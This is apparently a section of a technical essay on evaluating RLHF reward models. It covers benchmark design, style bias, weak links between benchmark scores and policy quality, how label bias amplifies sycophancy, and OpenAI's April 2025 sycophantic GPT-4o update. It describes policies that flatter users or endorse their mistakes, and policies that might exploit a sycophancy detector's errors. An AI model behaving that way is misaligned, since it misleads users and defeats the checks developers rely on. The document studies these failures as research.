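In the earlier example, labellers give length half the weight of quality, and the two vary independently. If these labellers label both the training data and the test, a reward model that at first ignores length will give it more weight as the developer adds their comparisons.

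| Weight on length | Agreement with the test labels | Accuracy on quality alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 85% |

The developer sees the test score rise by 15 points but doesn't see that accuracy on quality has fallen by the same amount. More data also reduces a real reward model's random errors, so its accuracy on quality might rise for a while before falling. The test score would still be highest once the model had copied the labellers' bias exactly.

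A biased test can also hide an improvement, and WorldPM partly attributes its flat results on subjective tests to this. How far a developer can trust a benchmark therefore depends on how its builders obtained the preference pairs.

### How four benchmarks build their pairs

*RewardBench* (2024) has 2,985 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning, each with a preferred and a rejected response. It takes many pairs from existing tests of language models, with labels checked by hand. It adds pairs of correct and faulty programs, and pairs that test whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. These added pairs can expose a reward model that overlooks a bug or favours needless refusals.

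*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a weakness of benchmarks built from existing preference data. To save money, their builders often take the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model can score well by recognising the strong model's style. In the earlier bullet-point example, a reward model that looked only for bullet points would get 70% of such pairs right.

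RM-Bench mostly removes this clue by having GPT-4o write both answers. For chat questions, the team induced GPT-4o to insert factual errors into correct answers. For mathematics and programming, they sampled several answers and used answer keys or automatic tests to find a right one and a wrong one. For prompts that a chatbot should refuse, an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answer instead.

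GPT-4o then produced three versions of each answer: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with formatting. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine pairs per prompt. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the three easy pairs, the styles match in the three normal pairs, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in the three hard pairs.

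One example shows why the hard pairs are useful. A reward model gave 4.48 to a sentence correctly saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which makes it wrong. Adding a clause to the end of the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced PPE, a benchmark with two parts. PPE Correctness uses questions with checkable answers from existing tests, with 32 responses to each. A reward model that favours well-formatted wrong answers loses points there. PPE Preference consists of about 16,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, so a reward model may gain points on it by rewarding the styles that voters prefer.

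This probably happened when Liu, Zeng and colleagues, who built Skywork-Reward-V2, compared public datasets. Reward models trained on the two datasets of Chatbot Arena votes came first and second on PPE Preference, with 69.4% and 67.1%. On RM-Bench they scored 58.4% and 55.6%, while most models trained on the better datasets scored about 70%.

The larger of these two datasets has about 100,000 votes and the smaller about 55,000. Training on the larger one gave higher scores on PPE Preference and RM-Bench, by 2.3 and 2.8 points, but lower scores on the other five benchmarks, including a drop from 64.0% to 60.3% on PPE Correctness. The datasets may differ in more than size, and each result comes from a single reward model, so this is only suggestive. A developer who looked only at PPE Preference would have concluded that the extra votes helped.

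The fourth benchmark is *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. A reward model is less likely to have seen new prompts during training. In five of the six subject areas, the reward model has to score the one correct response above three incorrect ones.

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, partly because they have to pick the correct response out of four instead of two. This lowers the accuracy of random guessing from 50% to 25%. If scores are independent and normally distributed, a reward model that gets 80% of separate pairs right will pick the correct response out of four only about 61% of the time.

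The sixth area, Ties, has 102 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one and give the correct answers similar scores. If it gives red 3, green 1 and brown 0.5, both correct answers score above the incorrect one, but the gap between red and green is four times the gap between green and brown. Ties can reveal such arbitrary preferences, which ordinary accuracy would miss.

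### When style opposes quality

RM-Bench's three difficulty levels make it possible to estimate how much a reward model relies on style. Liu, Zeng and colleagues published these results in 2025.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Effect of style relative to quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, first series, Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% | 1.2 |
| Nemotron, Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% | 1.0 |
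| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% | 0.8 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 79.4% | 74.2% | 62.8% | 0.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 0.2 |

The last column is an estimate that assumes score differences are normally distributed. For the 27-billion-parameter model, 71.9% accuracy on normal pairs means the correct answer leads by 0.58 standard deviations on average. The lead is 1.22 on easy pairs and −0.20 on hard ones, so style shifts it by about 0.71 in either direction. This shift is 1.2 times the lead from quality, which explains why the model did worse than guessing when style and quality conflicted.

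Nemotron and InternLM2 have almost the same average over the three levels, 72.2% and 72.1%, but InternLM2 scored 15 points higher on hard pairs. A developer who expects the policy to exploit formatting would have good reason to choose InternLM2, but could not tell that from the averages.

The newer Skywork model's accuracy was only 8.5 points lower on hard pairs than on normal ones, compared with 26 points lower for INF-ORM. Its curated training data probably helped, but the smallest model in the series, which has 0.6 billion parameters, was trained on the same data and scored only 54.8% on hard pairs. Curated data therefore did not stop a model with limited ability to recognise quality from relying on style.

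The hard pairs are an extreme test because, in the chat section, the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed incorrect ones 406. Some readers might reasonably prefer a full explanation with one error to a correct one-sentence summary, but RM-Bench always counts that choice as a mistake. A preference for length also lowers accuracy on some normal pairs, since the detailed incorrect chat answers are about 16% longer than the detailed correct ones.

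RM-Bench varies only length and formatting, so it cannot show whether a reward model favours flattery or false confidence.

### RewardBench gains that did not carry over

Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and on newer benchmarks. RewardBench scores were positively correlated with scores on the newer benchmarks overall, but as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, the other scores sometimes improved, worsened or stayed about the same. The following models from their results show how wide the spread was.

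| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of six other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, 8 billion parameters | 84.7 | 64.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| QRM-Gemma-2, 27 billion | 94.4 | 60.1 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 95.1 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 96.4 | 84.0 |

QRM-Gemma-2 scored almost 10 points higher than FsfairX on RewardBench but 4.5 points lower on the other benchmarks. INF-ORM led the smallest Skywork model by 9.9 points on RewardBench but by only 1.6 on the others. The best model on RewardBench was also the best on the other benchmarks, so a high RewardBench score is still some evidence of quality, but it is not enough to tell the models near the top apart.

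Chance is one reason. With 2,985 prompts, a score of 94% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the 0.7-point difference between QRM-Gemma-2 and INF-ORM could easily be random. Shared training data is probably another. Of the 20 models with the highest RewardBench scores, 16 used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. If models learned features from that data that help specifically on RewardBench, many of the leading models would share that advantage and have the same weaknesses elsewhere.

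### From benchmark scores to policies

Aouad and colleagues measured their square-root-log curve with a gold reward model. Developers don't have a gold reward model, so they need to know whether a benchmark can predict how well a reward model will work in use.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that, among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlate with worse results from reinforcement learning. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy. Many top models are closely related, so these findings come from fewer independent cases than there are models.

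Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with best-of-N results. They describe the scores only as a helpful signal for reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm. Best-of-N resembles the benchmark because the reward model picks from a fixed set of responses in both. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes in response to the reward model's scores and may start to write answers unlike any in the benchmark. Malik and colleagues also found that results could degrade significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different families of language models.

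Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained two policies with each of four reward models. The last two columns below give each policy's average score on four tests of chat ability.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of seven benchmarks | Llama 3.1 policy | Qwen2.5 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork, first series, Llama, 8 billion parameters | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
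| Skywork, first series, Gemma 2, 27 billion | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, 4 billion | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The seven-benchmark average ranked the reward models in the same order as the policies they produced. RewardBench wrongly ranked the Gemma model above the Qwen3 model. A severe test of one bias can also be a poor guide to overall results. The hard pairs of RM-Bench misranked two of the models, with the older Llama model scoring 49.3% and the Gemma model 42.1%, although the Gemma model produced better policies.

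One reward model with 93.1% accuracy on RewardBench left the Llama policy worse than before reinforcement learning but improved the Qwen policy by 5.9 points. This doesn't fit Malik and colleagues' warning about different families, because the reward model and the policy it harmed were both built on Llama. The results cover only four reward models, all from one company, so they cannot establish how much family matters. The chat tests may also be biased, since the team used two versions of Arena Hard, which relies on an AI judge.

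*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that scores on a fixed set of responses cannot distinguish a real correction from a harmful one. The proof applies to the main scores of RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, because none of these scores involves the starting policy.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of score differences. If a developer doubles every score, the order of the responses and the accuracy stay the same. But in the earlier example of consoling answers, policy training with the doubled scores and the same penalty would multiply the odds of such an answer by 11 instead of 3.3.

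### How a bias in labels reaches the policy

None of the four benchmarks has a category for users who state a mistaken belief, but labellers' preferences on such prompts can make a policy sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They divide the possible responses to a mistaken user into those that agree and those that correct the mistake. A mixed pair has one response of each kind. The bias statistic is

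B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the chance that labellers prefer the agreeing response in a mixed pair, and the average covers the responses that the starting policy would write. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model has learned from unlimited data, agreeing responses get a higher average score exactly when B is positive.

B can be negative even when agreement wins a majority of votes. Suppose the starting policy writes one agreeing response and five equally likely corrections. Labellers prefer the agreeing response to each of four corrections 65% of the time, but they prefer it to the fifth, which is excellent, only 2% of the time. The agreeing response wins 52.4% of the votes on average. The log-odds are 0.62 for each of the first four pairs and −3.89 for the last. Their average, B, is about −0.28, so the reward model favours correction on average.

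Shapira and colleagues also allow for a reward model that cannot reproduce the labels exactly. If every share of votes lies between 10% and 90% and the model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, any B above 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.22, still guarantees that the reward favours agreement. The number of comparisons does not affect B.

Whether the policy agrees with mistakes more often depends on the average scores under gentle optimisation, and more on the highest-scoring responses under stronger optimisation. In the idealised form of RLHF, agreement increases exactly when the average of exp(score/λ) is higher for agreeing responses than for corrections, where λ is the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The increase is also proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the starting share of agreeing responses. This product is 0.25 for a policy that agrees half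 the time but only about 0.02 for one that agrees 2% of the time, so agreement increases little in a policy that rarely endorses a mistake.

Best-of-N multiplies a response's original chance of being selected by N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of responses that score no higher. With N = 8, a response at the 90th percentile becomes 3.8 times as common, and a median one becomes one-sixteenth as common. Agreement increases when this multiplier is larger on average for agreeing responses than for corrections.

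A lot can depend on N, as two hypothetical reward models illustrate. In both cases, the starting policy agrees with the user's mistake 25% of the time.

- Reward model A scores excellent corrections 3, agreeing responses 2 and ordinary corrections 1. The policy writes these 5%, 25% and 70% of the time.
- Reward model B scores especially charming agreeing responses 3, all corrections 2 and ordinary agreeing responses 1. The policy writes these 2%, 75% and 23% of the time.

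With reward model A, best-of-N selects an agreeing response when at least one of the N responses agrees and none is an excellent correction, which has probability 0.95^N − 0.70^N. With reward model B, it selects an agreeing response when at least one response is especially charming or all are ordinary agreeing responses, which has probability 1 − 0.98^N + 0.23^N.

| N | Agreement with reward model A | Agreement with reward model B |
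|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 57% | 8% |
| 16 | 44% | 28% |
| 64 | 4% | 73% |

Reward model A favours agreement on average and B favours correction. A developer who tested them with N = 4 would choose B, but with N = 64, B would produce a policy that usually endorses the user's mistake.

Shapira and colleagues tested their account on factual questions to which they had added a user's wrong belief. For each prompt, they used a language model to generate 64 responses that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When they applied best-of-N to responses from a different language model, agreement rose with N on those prompts and fell on the others, as predicted.

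This is good evidence that an existing bias in the reward grows under selection. It does not show that labellers caused the bias, because the team tested finished reward models without measuring B in their training labels. Some of the bias may instead come from the models' limited ability to recognise the correct answer, as Fein and colleagues' results for small reward models suggested.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement. It subtracts a penalty from the score of each agreeing response. The penalty is λ times the logarithm of the ratio of the average exp(score/λ) for agreeing responses to the average for other responses. If that ratio is 1.5 and λ is 0.5, the penalty is about 0.2. Shapira and colleagues have not tested the correction in training, and it needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief.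 A policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

They suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because that person may share the mistake in the prompt. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing prompt writers' judgments with other people's. Votes on Chatbot Arena come from the people who wrote the prompts, and so do the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that OpenAI used in 2025.

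### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 had passed most of its tests. OpenAI had combined the new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Before release, OpenAI tested the model on mathematics, programming, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the model so that it could be compared with the existing version, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured it. OpenAI chose to launch because the users' response was positive.

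The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test had the weakness described at the start of this section. OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback it had added to training. If users click thumbs-up for flattery, that feedback trains the policy to flatter and makes the flattering policy look better in the test. A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely but would not have shown how much of it came from flattery.

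OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so feedback was not scarce. A forum post that quotes the statement, also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), includes the company's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A click records a reaction soon after the answer. Someone who enjoys hearing that a risky plan is brilliant may think differently a month later, and the click won't reflect that change.

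OpenAI thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift towards flattery, but that weakening its main reward signal also contributed. Changing the weights of the two signals can produce such a shift even if neither signal changes. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 lower than an honest one, and the user feedback signal scores it 0.8 higher. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the honest answer leads by 0.11, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.02. These numbers are only an illustration, because OpenAI has not published the real weights.

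Much about the cause is still uncertain, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly. The company could test its explanation by training one version without the thumbs signal and another with the thumbs signal but with the main signal's influence restored. If both versions were about equally free of flattery, the main signal's lost influence would be the more likely cause. If only the version without the thumbs signal improved, the most likely cause would be the thumbs signal itself.

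After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and could block a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give expert testers' impressions more weight and to let some users try certain models before release. These testers and users might notice other biases that the company has not yet thought to measure.
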